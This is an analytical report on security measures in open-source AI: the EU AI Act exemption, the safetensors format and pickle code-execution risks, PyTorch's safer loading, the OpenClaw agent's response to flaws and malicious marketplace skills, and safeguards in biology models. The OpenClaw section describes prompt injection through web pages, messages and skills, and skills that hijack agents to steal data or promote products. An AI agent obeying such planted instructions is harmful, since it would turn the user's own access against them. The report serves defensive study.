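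The open-source exemption is another reason providers disclose little. A provider of a general-purpose model normally has to produce technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the provider releases the model as open source, it only has to produce the copyright policy and the training data summary, unless the model poses systemic risk.

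To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it without restrictions, and its developer must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. Almost 70% of the models on Hugging Face have no licence and so don't qualify. Some developers who rely on the exemption may therefore be mistaken.

A RAIL licence could also disqualify a model from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, because the licence restricts how people may use the model. In that case, a university that releases a general-purpose model and forbids its use for harassment would have to provide more documentation than one that allows any use. The extra work would be modest for a large company, but a small team might drop the restrictions to avoid it. No one seems to have studied whether this has happened.

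Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to check automatically whether a repository needs documentation under the Act, tell the owner what is missing and offer a template. This would help developers who don't know the rules, and would probably reach far more of them than a guide they have to find themselves. The template could also produce tens of thousands of identical paragraphs, as happened with risk sections. Software can do more when the precaution is technical, as with safetensors, a file format Hugging Face developed to store models more safely.

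## A safer file format for sharing models

Safetensors protects people only from programs hidden in downloaded model files, which can run when someone opens the model. It has spread much further than voluntary model cards with useful risk sections, mainly because Hugging Face did most of the work of switching for developers and then made the format the default.

### What can happen when a model file opens

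A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers. For years, most developers saved those numbers with pickle, a feature of the Python programming language that can store almost anything a program uses. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what it stores, and the computer carries them out when someone opens the file. These instructions normally just restore the numbers, but they can also start other programs. An attacker can therefore publish a model that works as advertised but steals passwords while it loads.

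*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious models on Hugging Face that stole login details or let an attacker control the victim's computer remotely. Security researchers had been warning about pickle since 2011, but EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* notes that few people in machine learning knew about the problem.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains labels that give the name and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It has no place for code that would run when the file is opened. But it also can't describe how the model's parts fit together, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Some models come with separate code for this purpose, and a user who agrees to run it is again exposed to the risk of malicious code.

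### The conversion tool and the new defaults

Hugging Face promoted the format as faster as well as safer. According to EleutherAI's post, written jointly with Hugging Face and the image-generator company Stability AI, models load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. That is the developers' own figure, but anyone who regularly loads models can easily check whether they load faster.

Thousands of models were still in the old format, so Hugging Face built a conversion tool, which was in use by November 2022. Anyone can enter the address of any public model, and the tool makes a safetensors copy and sends it to the model's owner as a proposed change. Many owners received proposals they had not asked for, which they could accept with a click, decline or ignore.

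Hugging Face then changed the default settings in Transformers, its main software library for loading and running models, in stages:

- At first, Transformers loaded the safetensors copy of a model if there was one and the user had installed the safetensors software.
- In 2023, after an outside security audit found no critical flaw in the format, Hugging Face included that software with Transformers, as *pypi transformers 4.30.0* records.
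- In late 2023, Transformers began saving models as safetensors unless the developer changed a setting, according to the release notes in *pypi transformers 4.35.0*.
- In January 2026, version 5 removed that setting. alm0stsurely's *The Breaking Change* (2026) describes how another program that still used it had to be rewritten.

In a code review on GitHub, a developer explained that the safe-saving option was off by default at first and was turned on a few releases later, to make the transition as smooth as possible. A sudden change would have left people with older software unable to open the new files, and they might have blamed the format.

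After the change in late 2023, a student who trained a model with Transformers and saved it in the usual way got a safetensors file, perhaps without ever having heard of pickle. Saving in pickle, the older and less safe format, required an extra setting.

### Why 95.7% and 13.9% can both be right

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) measured the early spread of the format, using data up to August 2024. The study examined 1,032 model repositories (online folders that hold a model's files) that were created before safetensors was released and last changed by their owners in 2024. It found 418 commits, or recorded changes, that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these came from owners accepting the conversion tool's proposals.

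They also collected 43,596 of the tool's proposals from across the platform. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open, neither accepted nor declined.

The 95.7% is the share of new safetensors files that came from the tool, while the 13.9% is the share of the tool's proposals that owners accepted. To take an invented example, suppose the tool sends proposals to 100 owners, 14 accept, and one other owner adds a safetensors file without help. The tool then accounts for 14 of the 15 additions, or 93%, even though only 14% of its proposals succeeded.

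The two groups of repositories also differed in that the 1,032 were old models that somebody still maintained, while the proposals went to all sorts of models, including abandoned ones. Some of the 1,032 may have qualified only because their owners accepted a proposal in 2024, which counted as a change to the repository. Every model in this smaller group was older than the format, so somebody had to convert it or save it again. The group excludes models that people trained later and saved as safetensors by default, so the 95.7% is little evidence of how the format spread among new models.

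It isn't evidence of 400 separate decisions either, because the tool made 131 conversions on a single day, 27 March 2024. Casey and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face had released a new version of the tool, because a month earlier the security firm HiddenLayer had shown how to hijack the old one, which had to open pickle files to convert them. Or someone in charge of many models may have accepted a whole batch.

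### Why most proposals stayed open

Casey and colleagues think many developers did not trust the tool or did not want to use it. This may be true of some, but an unanswered proposal is weak evidence of distrust, because an owner who uploaded a model for a university course and never logged in again would also leave the proposal open. Only 27 of the proposals had comments from at least two people, so almost nobody gave a reason.

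The few who did comment mostly worried that the converted model would behave differently. Some had good reason to worry, and reported corrupted files, models that failed to load, and one conversion that produced the base model's output instead of the fine-tuned version's. A careful owner therefore had to test the new file before accepting it, which took much longer than accepting it untested.

Owners accepted 12.7% of proposals in 2023 and 30.6% in 2024. They may have become more confident once safetensors was the default. But the overall rate was only 13.9%, so proposals from 2024 must have been a small share of the total, and they may have gone to more active owners. Owners accepted 93% of proposals from Hugging Face staff, so a change in the number of staff proposals could also have moved the average.

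Accepting a proposal did not remove the danger completely, because 98.7% of the repositories that converted also kept the old pickle file. Owners had a good reason to keep it, since some users' software could open nothing else. Recent versions of Transformers load the safetensors copy when both are present, which protects most people who use that library. Someone with older software may still open the pickle file, and an attacker who gets into the owner's account can still tamper with that file. Casey and colleagues recommend deleting it, but an owner who does so risks complaints and gains nothing personally.

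### Precautions that also save effort

In one of the discussions, a developer asked what safetensors was for. Another recommended it mainly for its speed, answering that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that the files loaded much faster in a popular program for generating images.

One comment can't show what most developers thought, and Casey and colleagues found other discussions in which people did worry about pickle. But the comment shows why faster loading helped Hugging Face promote the format. If security had been the only argument, Hugging Face would have had to convince each developer that an attack was likely enough to justify the trouble of switching. Developers who doubted this could still want faster loading, and they got the protection too.

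Few other precautions asked of outside practitioners have such an advantage. Filtering hazardous biology out of training data takes computing time and makes the model no faster, and a paragraph about misuse doesn't improve a model's test scores. People who design precautions could look for a similar benefit, or at least reduce the time and computing the precautions require as much as possible. The faulty conversions show how easily a little extra work can outweigh the benefit. Saving a few seconds each time a model loads may not seem worthwhile to a developer who has to spend an afternoon checking that it still works.

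Relying on speed is also risky. Developers who adopt a format because it is fast have no reason to stay with it if a faster but less safe one appears, and no reason to delete their old pickle files. A default setting helps more with the first problem than the second, because it determines how people save new files but does not change existing ones.

### New models in 2026

In March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. That count included models of every age and many that offered both formats.

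Pickle is much less common in new models. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Only 929 of them (9.3%) contained pickle files, which suggests that most people who publish popular models no longer use the format. The exceptions include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a lack of money or expertise can't be the only reason for staying with pickle. The drop from 44.9% to 9.3% doesn't measure how quickly developers changed their habits, because only the first figure includes years of old models.

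Some of the other 90.7% used safe formats besides safetensors, such as GGUF, which is common for running language models on home computers. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for safetensors alone. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (2026) puts adoption at 6.6% of models, while Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the platform's default format and mentions "tens of thousands of models".

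Both figures could be roughly right if the low one covers everything ever uploaded, because repositories without model files can't adopt a file format but still lower the adoption rate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2.67 million public repositories in February 2026. About half of those more than six months old were smaller than 300 megabytes. Wu and colleagues excluded these because they had noticed that repositories without model files were often small.

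### PyTorch's change to safer loading

Safetensors helps only if a model's publisher uses it. PyTorch, the software most developers use to build models, has since made pickle files less dangerous to open. Since 2022 it had offered a restricted loading mode that runs only a short list of approved instructions and stops with an error if it finds any others. Few people benefit from an option they have to find and switch on, so PyTorch's developers made this mode the default from version 2.6, after two versions of warnings.

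In the announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki used the example of a ByteDance intern who attacked large training runs by hiding code in saved models. Users can still approve extra instructions one at a time or turn the restriction off.

The new default protects people even when a publisher has ignored requests to convert its files, but it also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted loader would refuse. People had downloaded those 219 repositories nearly 80 million times in a month.

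Some maintainers responded by turning the protection off for all their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its own models need instructions that aren't on the approved list. Flair users may therefore believe that PyTorch is protecting them when it isn't. Safe defaults work because most people leave them alone, but people also leave alone a bad default set by a library they depend on.

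PyTorch may eventually stop relying on pickle. Hugging Face handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 and is working with PyTorch's developers on using the format inside PyTorch.

### Projects that use flagged models

Hugging Face also shows warnings about models that security scanners have flagged as unsafe. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked at whether developers use such models anyway. They searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models from the database of the security firm Protect AI, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 projects.

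Those 5,040 projects aren't necessarily under attack, because a flagged model may contain a weakness but no attack, and a project can mention a model without loading it. The flagged model mentioned most often was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Apart from test models, the most common was a sentiment classifier, which 449 projects mentioned. Other people had adapted it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

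Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 program files that named a flagged model, to see how the code handled it. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check that the file was genuine or safe. They identified 533 places where code loaded a model with a pickle-type weakness in a way they considered unsafe. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these, and in the other 261 the developer had either switched off an available safeguard or not mentioned it in the code.

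The 261 probably overstates the danger, because not mentioning a safeguard is very different from switching it off. Code that loads a file with PyTorch and doesn't mention the restriction is unsafe with an old version, but from 2.6 onwards the restriction applies automatically, so updating PyTorch is enough to make that code safer. If a developer switched the restriction off to get rid of an error message, they stay exposed until somebody edits the code.

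Many libraries download models through the same few functions, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these functions warn the developer, or ask for approval, before fetching a flagged model. This would reach people who never look at a model's page, but it would only work if the warnings were usually right. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a Flair model with over a million downloads as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless. Few developers would do that, and after several false alarms they would probably approve every download.

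## OpenClaw: security measures in one developer's open-source agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that acts on its user's own computer and accounts. The user writes to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and a language model decides which commands to run, which files to change, and what to send and to whom. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Users can extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that they download from ClawHub, the project's marketplace. A malicious skill can do more damage than a malicious model file, because the agent following its instructions may already have access to the user's email, files and passwords.

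During 2026, Steinberger and a growing team added scanners, tightened settings, brought in a security adviser and partnered with several companies. Most of these steps have at least a rough date, so the order of events gives some idea of what persuaded the team to take them.

### Why it spread before it was secure

The project took its present name on 29 January 2026 and opened ClawHub at about the same time. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project gained 60,000 GitHub stars (roughly, public bookmarks) within four days. Willison (2026) put the total at 196,000 by 15 February, less than three months after the first recorded change to the code.

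OpenClaw was popular because people who couldn't program could install it, and it could do almost anything they could do on their own machines. The same features made it dangerous. The security firm HiddenLayer, quoted by The Hacker News, found that the agent had full access to the computer unless the user switched on a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running commands. It also relied on the language model for many security decisions. Instructions hidden in a web page or a message can mislead a language model, and an agent that reads other people's messages is likely to encounter such instructions.

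Until January, Steinberger made every decision alone. Li and colleagues note that even after outsiders began to contribute, the project had no security response team and did not require skills to be reviewed before they appeared on ClawHub. This is normal for a hobby project with a few hundred users, but OpenClaw outgrew that stage in about a week, too little time to recruit a security team.

### The first five months

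- Late January: the project fixed a serious flaw through which a malicious web page could take control of the agent. The security firm DepthFirst had found it, and the details became public on 3 February, after the fix, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. This was the usual order for coordinated disclosure.
- Early February: Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (12%). Other security firms published similar warnings, and ClawHub let signed-in users report suspicious skills.
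- Around 8 February: OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would check every skill. It also named Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, as lead security adviser and promised four security documents.
- 14 February: Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. According to SecurityWeek, a foundation would take over the project with OpenAI's financial and technical support.
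- 24 February: SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026) reported that recent releases had moved towards safer default settings.
- March: the chip maker NVIDIA released NemoClaw, which adds security and privacy controls to OpenClaw for companies.
- 1 June: ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help to screen skills and document what each one does.

### Which promises the project kept

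In the February announcement, the project said it would publish a threat model, a security roadmap, details of an audit of all its code, and a formal process for reporting flaws, all "in the coming days".

The project kept the first promise almost at once. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenClaw Trust* dates the threat model's online folder to 6 February. A threat model lists the ways someone might attack a system, so that developers can decide what to defend. The version in the project's documentation, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, is labelled "1.0-draft".

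OpenClaw first tracked its security plans as public entries on GitHub, according to jcmunera.pages.dev, a personal website. In May the project published a fuller roadmap that separated finished work from work in progress and research. One unfinished item was moving the agent's records from loose files into a database, so that the program would need to touch fewer files. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reported that version 2.0 did this for users' sessions in August.

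As far as the public documents show, the project only partly kept its promise about reporting. By mid-February, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* told people where to report a flaw privately and what to include. The February announcement had also mentioned defined response times, but the only one that seems to be public is a 48-hour limit for a first look at suggested additions to the threat model, which are much less urgent than flaws that attackers could use.

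The audit promise is the most doubtful. The first audit report on the project's blog appeared in September, but that audit took place under a programme that OpenAI only announced in June, so it can't be the one promised in February. The project may have published some findings from the promised audit as individual advisories instead.

### What 470 advisories have in common

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 advisories (notices of security flaws) by the part of OpenClaw that contained the flaw. They were filed between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that ended on 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while developers were still adding fixes for the first group, and the remaining 247 were filed by mid-April.

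| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway, which connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands the agent may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| The link between the agent's decisions and its tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| The sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plug-ins | 28 | 6.0% |
| Everything else | 17 | 3.6% |

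Many of these flaws came from a few design decisions. OpenClaw had no central check on whom and what to trust, so each part ran its own. Each of 15 connections to messaging apps had separate code for deciding whether a sender was allowed to give orders, and this code repeatedly identified people by details they could change. The command rules checked a command's wording, although the same command can be worded in many ways. The strength of the sandbox depended on how the underlying software was configured. The agent also trusted an installed skill as much as its owner's instructions.

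Separate checks also make repairs less effective. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three advisories, each rated moderate or high, whose flaws together let an outsider without a password run programs on the user's computer. A developer who fixes one flaw at a time may never notice such a combination. The project now runs 148 automatic rules, each based on an earlier advisory or review finding, to stop old mistakes from returning in new code. These rules should help less with small flaws that are dangerous only in combination.

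The number of advisories is a poor measure of how unsafe OpenClaw was compared with other software, because hardly any other young project had so many people searching it for flaws. In a post for OpenClaw, Steinberger cited GitHub figures showing that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, about 12 a day. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The 470 advisories probably correspond to the published reports. The project rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Its maintainers decided which reports were invalid and had an interest in keeping the number of valid ones low, but curl's maintainers also had trouble with worthless reports.

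The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw later in the year and confirmed 24 flaws, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Two were high-severity and none was critical, whereas the gateway alone had accounted for seven critical advisories by April. One audit isn't directly comparable with ten weeks of reports from anyone who chose to submit them, but the difference suggests that the worst flaws had become harder to find. The auditors still found familiar problems recurring: permissions got lost between the steps of a request, the same thing had several internal names, and the agent sometimes acted on something other than what it had checked.

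### Exposed installations

On 31 January, Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable devices and services, found 21,639 OpenClaw installations open to connections from anywhere, SecurityWeek reported. By 8 February, Censys had found more than 30,000. This was partly because OpenClaw's default settings at the time made the gateway available on every network the computer was connected to.

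Those 30,000 exposed installations had not necessarily been hacked, since most required a secret token before a visitor could see or control anything. They were still a target, because an earlier fault had let some visitors bypass the login. The number exposed rose by about 40% in eight days, but the project was growing at least as fast. The share of installations that were exposed may therefore have fallen, so the increase doesn't show that users were becoming more careless.

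Both counts predate SecureMac's report of safer defaults, so they can't show whether the new settings worked. Testing that would require a later count with the same method and an estimate of how many people were running OpenClaw. The number of users is hard to estimate because people install the software on their own machines.

### What got past the scanners

The February scanning system sent each new skill to VirusTotal, where a language model summarised what the code did. ClawHub approved skills judged harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned everything daily. The project admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can mislead an agent in plain English without containing anything a virus scanner would recognise.

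Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs. A third carried similar malware in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. Of the other two, one steered users towards products that earned its publisher a commission, and the other used people's agents to push up the price of a cryptocurrency token. After Unit 42 reported the skills, ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts.

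Five is a small number for a marketplace of that size, but Unit 42 counted only the skills it found and gives no rate. The details are more worrying than the count. The scanners missed two data-stealing skills that used much the same trick as more than 300 skills from the first wave. JFrog, another security firm, publicly described the oversized skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, so the project missed or did not act on the warning for about two months.

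When it started working with NVIDIA, OpenClaw published scan results for 67,453 skills. Its combined system judged 206 of them malicious, or 0.3%, compared with Koi's 12% in February. Scanning and bans probably did reduce the share, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement. Koi did its own analysis, while the later figure comes from the marketplace's own system and omits any malicious skills it missed. A few publishers can also change the early percentage a lot. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account had uploaded more than 300 infected skills. If Koi counted most of those, banning that account would have removed most of the 341 malicious skills Koi found.

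In the same data, the scanners rarely agreed. NVIDIA's tool flagged 48.7% of skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the project's own code check 6.6%, and all three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. The project's team argues, correctly, that the scanners look for different things. Still, the combined system labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, more than a third of the total, and users who see warnings that often will soon stop reading them. In one month this spring, the team handled around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly flagged.

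ClawHub has done better when the problem was easy to define. On 17 June Manifold Security reported 23 skills that outsiders had published under official-looking names, though there was no evidence of malicious code in them. ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and removed all 23 within two days, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*.

### The sandbox that stayed off

Steinberger writes that the team restricted which commands and senders the agent accepts, moved passwords out of places where the model could read them, and accepted that some features would stop working for ordinary users. The team did change its practice, but ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0, released at the end of August, stored secrets without encryption and had its new sandbox for untrusted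 code off by default.

In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainers explain that safe defaults are difficult because users complained whenever they tightened restrictions, and loosening them risked incidents. Asking users to approve each command doesn't solve this. According to the May roadmap, requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, and after a few minutes people switch to a mode that approves everything. Safetensors had no such conflict because the safe format was also faster and took nothing away from most users, whereas a sandbox limits the capabilities people install OpenClaw for.

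New features can also undermine an earlier security decision. In the spring, Steinberger defended OpenClaw's design by pointing out that each agent was meant for one trusted person, and that anyone who shared an agent also shared its access. Version 2.0 then let several people share a session. The project may have good reasons for this, but the permission problems that Trail of Bits found matter more as a result.

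### What persuaded the project

Of the possible causes of the first measures, public incidents best fit the order of events. The partnership with VirusTotal to scan skills came within days of the reports about malicious skills, and Unit 42 states that those reports prompted it. The scanning also targets the reported problem, since it checks skills for malware but does not address flaws in the agent itself.

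The effect of press attention is difficult to separate from that of the incidents, because both came in the same fortnight. Coverage clearly made the incidents more embarrassing, but coverage alone did not always persuade Steinberger to make changes. In February a widely reported paper, *Agents of Chaos*, described how 20 researchers had attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. Steinberger objected that they had switched off the protections first, and he explained the design rather than announcing a change. The project fixed the January flaw before the details were public, which is weak evidence that it would act without press coverage.

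Steinberger's move to OpenAI came too late to explain the early steps, since the project already had its scanner, adviser, threat model and reporting rules by 14 February. Talks with OpenAI may have begun earlier, and a developer about to join a large company might want to improve his project's security first, but no public evidence supports this. The move probably had more effect on later measures. OpenAI has since provided computing resources, a tool that looks for flaws, and the programme behind the Trail of Bits audit (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026).

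Business users seem to have influenced the later changes most. Steinberger writes that most of the tightening protects against threats between multiple users, which most people never face, and that the team did it because companies now run OpenClaw in their daily operations. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, since hobbyists lost some features in the changes. But the post was also meant to reassure companies, so it may overstate their role. The timing fits his account, though. The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw* presents the March product as an answer to corporate IT departments' worries, and Olson (2026), in *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, had raised the same worry in February.

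Outside experts mostly affected what the project could do once its developer wanted to act. A lone developer could not have built a malware scanner in a week, but could accept VirusTotal's. O'Reilly became an adviser after demonstrating a weakness in the project. Later Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, NVIDIA sent engineers, and Microsoft and GitHub helped through a fund for open-source security. These organisations also had something to gain. Several build products on OpenClaw, and the security firm AISLE advertises itself as the top source of OpenClaw disclosures. Steinberger calls every confirmed flaw in the project "a career trophy" for whoever finds it.

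### What this means for less famous projects

By late August OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars, and GitHub calls it the fastest-growing project in its history. NVIDIA won't offer help to someone who maintains an agent with 300 users, and security firms may not notice if a malicious add-on for that agent does damage. If OpenClaw changed because of publicized incidents and free help, most small projects won't have the same reasons to change.

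OpenClaw is more useful as a rough upper limit on the security to expect from similar volunteer projects. It had more outside help than almost any volunteer project can expect, yet it still left its sandbox off and kept a publicly reported malicious skill online for two months. A project with the same design and less help would probably do worse. One with a narrower purpose might do better, because it could block dangerous commands without disappointing its users.

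Some of the measures could still reach small developers. ClawHub applied its security check to everyone who submitted a skill, including people who had never thought about security, and so covered thousands of skills. GitHub's fund took in 50 open-source projects in the same round as OpenClaw. One of OpenClaw's maintainers learned more about what to ask AI agents to do, and another valued meeting maintainers who faced the same problems. A better test of outside help would compare those 50 projects a year later with similar ones that applied but were not accepted.

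## Safeguards in biology models built mostly by universities

OpenClaw got outside help because so many people used it. Most AI models for biology have a small specialist audience and come from university groups, which seldom get money to maintain software after publishing a paper on it. Some of these models could help someone design something dangerous, yet very few of their developers document any safeguard.

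### What the models do and why they can't refuse

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, and a model can learn patterns from millions of these strings, much as a chatbot learns from text. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, designs new proteins to meet set requirements, such as binding to a particular target. Other models write stretches of DNA or propose small molecules that might work as drugs.

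Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review what researchers have achieved with biology models. In one project, researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to produce 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus evade the immune system helps vaccine makers prepare, but it could also help someone who wants to create such a virus. Still, nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory, and Chan and colleagues consider the need for hands-on laboratory skill a substantial barrier.

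A chatbot can sometimes tell from the wording of a request that the user means harm, and decline, but a protein model receives only a sequence or a set of coordinates. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, a comment to the US government, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) point out that this input doesn't reliably show what the user intends. A cancer researcher and an attacker could enter the same sequence. Curtis and colleagues, who work on protein design themselves, add that a model that withheld some structures would fail at its scientific task.

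Safeguards therefore have to go elsewhere. Developers can leave hazardous data out of training, restrict who uses the model, or check what it produces. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI agents may reduce the expertise a person needs to use biology models, by choosing a suitable model, running it and interpreting the results. An agent can refuse to do this only if its own developer has trained it to.

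### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, published a survey of these safeguards in the first half of 2026. Its researchers searched academic databases for papers on biology models released since September 2024 and got about 34,000 results. They used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest, then manually checked every safeguard the language models had identified. The final database has 1,196 biology models.

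Epoch counted safeguards such as filtered training data, blocked outputs and restricted access, without judging whether they worked. Only 3.2% of the models in its database had any of these safeguards, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the database also includes. The table shows approximate counts calculated from Epoch's percentages.

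| | Frontier language models | Other biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the database | 22 | 1,174 |
| With a documented safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |
| With a documented risk assessment | 18 (82%) | 12 (1%) |
| With a test for dangerous abilities | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |

The 3.2% therefore makes biology developers look more careful than they are. Of the 17 biological models with safeguards, about 11 used safety techniques applied after training, six filtered their training data and one blocked harmful outputs. (One model must have used two of these.)

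Better-known models had safeguards somewhat more often. Epoch chose 72 notable models based on signs such as citations and publication in *Nature* or *Science*, and about 25 of them had a safeguard. If those 72 include all the frontier language models, then about four of the other 50 (8%) had one.

In an earlier Epoch count, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in 2025 that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biology models had safeguards. They gave priority to recent frontier models, whereas the later survey also covered obscure ones, so comparing the two percentages doesn't reveal a trend.

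### How many models needed a safeguard

A model that helps chemists design a more durable enzyme for washing powder probably needs no biosecurity measures. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended scrutiny only for certain biological models, such as those that their developers claim have capabilities of concern. Developers released the trained parameters of only about 23% of the models in Epoch's database. To use many of the others, an outsider would have to repeat the training, though this can be cheap for a small model.

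Some safeguards also go unreported. Epoch relied on papers, so it would miss a restriction mentioned only on a download page, or a team's decision to drop some data after a private conversation with a biosecurity expert. Its manual checks removed safeguards that the software had reported by mistake, but nobody checked all the remaining papers for safeguards the software had missed. The true share is probably higher than 1.4%, but it would be near 95% only if Epoch had missed a great many safeguards.

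RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find out which AI biological tools could do serious damage. They gathered 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, and chose 57 of those to assess in detail for potential for misuse, maturity and ease of access (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index*). According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 (23%) were rated "Red", meaning high concern. Another 15 were rated "Amber", meaning that they should be assessed case by case.

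Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the Red group, those rated most dangerous, were fully open (61.5%). With so few tools, reclassifying two of the eight as partly restricted would lower the share to 46%. Availability also counted towards the rating, which may have pushed some open tools into the Red group. A fully open tool can still have a safeguard, since a developer can filter the training data and then release everything.

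It would be useful to know how many of the 13 have safeguards, but Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed. Epoch shares its safeguard data only on request. Both organisations have a good reason, since a public list of dangerous, unprotected tools would help people who want to misuse them.

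The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the models that need a safeguard have one. If 23% of the 367 shortlisted tools had high potential for misuse and none of the other tools did, that would be about 84 tools, or 7% of the 1,131. At the same rate, about 88 of Epoch's 1,174 biological models would need a safeguard, and the 17 that have one could make up at most a fifth of those. The 23% may be too high for the whole shortlist, because the 57 finalists were the most advanced tools. If only a third as many models needed a safeguard, the 17 could make up more than half of them, but only if all 17 needed one.

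### The protein designers' pledge

Baker directs the Institute for Protein Design, which held a summit on AI safety in October 2023. According to UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design holds AI safety summit*, the guests included leading academics, philanthropic organisations and the White House science office. GeekWire (2024) reported that the organisers modelled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for genetic engineering while the technique was still new.

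The discussions led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, a statement with ten voluntary commitments published in March 2024. More than 100 scientists signed at first, and 186 had signed by April 2025, including Baker, the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold and the geneticist George Church.

The signatories promised to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for hazardous sequences. They also promised to keep evaluating their own software, reduce any meaningful risks they found and report concerning research. They suggested limiting the release of a system whose risks they couldn't resolve as one way to reduce risks, but didn't require it, so a scientist could release every model in full and still keep the pledge. They also wrote that the benefits of sharing scientific methods openly "strongly outweigh potential risks",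 and warned against using safety as an unjustified excuse for secrecy.

The organisers did not intend to enforce the pledge. Ian Haydon, who helped prepare the statement, told GeekWire that implementation was "the next and most important step". A commentary from DeepLearning.AI, *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, found that the commitments contained many general principles but relatively few concrete actions. In January 2025 about 40 people met in Washington, with others taking part remotely, to work out how to put the pledge into practice. Better DNA screening was prominent among their recommendations, which are summarised in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*.

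Screening DNA orders is a sensible priority, since a design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. It also requires little from model developers, because DNA companies do most of the screening. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) agrees that screening is critical but considers it one of the last chances to stop a hazard, and argues that catching a threat at the design stage would be more effective.

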